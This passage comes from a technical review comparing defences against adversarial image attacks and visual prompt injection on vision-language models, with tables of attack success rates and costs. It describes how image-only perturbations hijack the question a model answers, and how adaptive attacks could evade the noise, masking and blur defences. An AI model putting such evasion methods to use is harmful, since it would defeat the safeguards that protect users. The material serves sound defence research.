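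TTC, an earlier defence in the same comparison, pushes the features as far as it can from where they started, without a target to guide them. It reaches 24.5% accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy by more than eight points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the missing target, so for them the direction of the change matters as well as its size. They also note that earlier work with random noise had failed to show that attacks on CLIP are fragile, which is discouraging for a rule that disturbs the input only with noise.

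The fourth step selects the best-scoring version of the image. Without it, the defence passes on the last version. Selection raises accuracy under attack by 1.3 percentage points on general images, 0.2 on fine-grained categories, 0.5 on scenes and 0.4 on specialised images. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how the defence makes the candidates, even though the score used to choose among them comes from the model and the defence was built around that score.

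Under a 50-step PGD attack at 4/255, accuracy on scenes is 43.8%, higher than the 39.8% on clean images. This can't be accuracy under the worst possible attack, which never exceeds clean accuracy because an attacker can always leave the image alone. Nie and colleagues suggest that the defence uses information in the perturbations about the boundary between classes. An attack that pushes directly away from the correct label also indicates the direction back to it. On ImageNet, accuracy is 46.9% under an attack that aims at a particular wrong class, compared with 60.3% under one that pushes the image away from its correct label.

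The attacks in these tests target CLIP but not the added defence. An adaptive attacker could also require the features of the attacked image and its blurred version to stay similar, so that the second step lets the image through. Nie and colleagues give a reason to think this would need larger changes to the image, because low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed a budget of about 16 levels to do the damage of ordinary attacks at two. That argument needs a direct test. The defence does little against colour attacks, where accuracy is 3.7%, compared with 2.2% without a defence. Blurring doesn't remove a change of colour, so the guide that the defence relies on is wrong too.

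### Votes in models that write answers

Voting is harder when the model writes sentences, since the answers for two copies can have the same meaning in different words. SmoothVLM, the voting defence from *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, uses a second language model to check whether each answer carries out the attacker's aim. It then returns a random answer from the majority side. The paper defines this check as a comparison with the text the attacker wanted. A real defender wouldn't know that text and would need a more general test for suspicious answers.

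The paper reports attack success rates of 0% to 5.0% on two models, while the defended models recover 67.3% to 95.0% of the content of clean images. The 67.3% result means the masks can hide a good deal of a clean image.

The same paper also tries an adaptive attack that averages over random masks while optimising the patch. Its success rate remained extremely low, and the loss didn't reach the level needed for the attack to work. The paper argues that such attacks are hard because a written answer involves many successive outputs, and because one ordinary attack already takes 8,000 rounds and at least half an hour. Averaging over masks would multiply that time. But attacks that use one random draw per step have broken other randomised defences, and they take no longer than an ordinary attack. The time argument therefore isn't strong, and the result shows only that this particular search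 failed.

*SmoothGuard* runs the model on the input itself and on nine copies with noise of 0.1, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and divides the ten answers into two groups. It returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group. This requires no knowledge of the attacker's goal. However, the method always forms two groups, even when all ten answers mean the same thing, and if the attack works on most copies, the larger group will contain the attacker's answers.

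The tests paired harmful requests with one adversarial image made in advance for each model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate over seven kinds of harmful request fell from 41.4% to 23.5%. The rate for fraud fell from 51.3% to 16.9%, but the rate for malware fell only from 34.1% to 27.3%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack succeeded only 3.5% of the time without a defence, so there was little room for improvement. In a smaller test, stronger noise helped up to a point: success fell from 58.8% without a defence to 30.9% with noise of 0.1 and about 26% with noise of 0.3.

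These results don't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the vote, because *SmoothGuard* reports no figures for a single noisy copy. It also reports no attack optimised against the noise and the grouping.

### Five defences against the same attack

A side-by-side test appeared in May 2026 in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its new attack changes which question the model answers. A user might ask whether a picture contains any cutlery, and the model answers as if asked which animal it shows. The attack perturbs only the image, with a budget of 16/255, and leaves the text of the question unchanged.

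The table gives the attack success rates on MiniGPT4-llama2, the model used to make the perturbations. Without a defence, the attack almost always succeeds on this model.

| Defence | Model runs | COCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 1 | 13.73% | 31.07% | 32.73% |
| Random rotation by up to 15 degrees | 1 | 22.55% | 33.01% | 30.91% |
| JPEG compression | 1 | 12.75% | 17.48% | 20.59% |
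| SmoothVLM, five masked copies | 5 | 0.00% | 0.97% | 5.45% |
| DPS, three cropped views and a correction | 4 | 52.94% | 71.84% | 55.45% |

SmoothVLM is clearly the best here, but the comparison was uneven. When making the perturbation, Yang and colleagues averaged the loss over six versions of the image: unchanged, rescaled, rotated, brightened or darkened, blurred, and with added noise. They therefore optimised it to withstand rotation and, to some extent, resizing, but not blacked-out pixels or a vote. An attack that also averaged over random masks might change the ranking.

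The test also doesn't separate the effect of the masks from that of the vote. If the attack survives in one masked copy out of ten, using a single masked copy would cut its success from nearly 100% to 10%, and a vote over five would cut it to 0.9%. Masking alone would then account for most of the improvement, with one copy instead of five. An extra row of results for a single masked copy would show how much each contributes.

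There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Yang and colleagues say they sampled 500 images from each dataset, but the COCO percentages are consistent with a sample of 102 and can't come from 500. With 102 images, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The attack success rate counts only answers that do what the attacker wanted, so a defence that made the model produce nonsense would also score 0%.

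TV selection wasn't among the five defences, and it would work poorly against this attack. The attack optimised the perturbation to survive added noise and penalised high frequencies, which made the perturbation smoother.

### What the methods cost

The clearest advantage of TV selection is that it takes little computation. Computing the TV of ten copies of a 224 by 224 photograph takes about three million subtractions. LLaVA-1.5-7B turns an image into 576 tokens and needs about eight trillion operations to process them, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token. On that estimate, the TV calculation adds less than a millionth to the computation needed to run the model once.

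| Method | What it reads | Model runs per image | Attack aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV selection | roughness of the copies | 1 | none published |
| Randomised smoothing | answers | 100 or more for a useful certificate | proof covers every attack within the radius |
| Lyu and colleagues | a noisy view, then answers | as above, plus a mask network each time | proof covers every attack within the radius |
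| Shi and colleagues | side-task loss | several gradient steps for each limit tried | yes, on both tasks |
| SmoothVLM | answers | 5 in the May 2026 test | yes, averaged over masks |
| *SmoothGuard* | meaning of the answers | 10 | no |
| Nie and colleagues | change in features | 2, plus 3 gradient steps if needed | not in the main tests |

For a small model, the extra runs may not matter much. Nie and colleagues found that CLIP alone took 3.37 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. Their defence took 4.16 milliseconds on clean images, most of which pass the first check, and 26.18 on attacked ones. A competing defence that tunes CLIP's text prompts for every image took about 176 milliseconds. If the card processed copies one after another at CLIP's speed, a vote over ten copies would take about 34 milliseconds and a certificate from 100,000 copies would take more than five minutes.

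Running a large model that writes long answers ten times can multiply the computing bill by ten. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the bill. A defender who can afford only one run can't use voting, but can still use TV selection, JPEG compression, or a noisy copy picked at random. The random pick doesn't require making the other nine copies.
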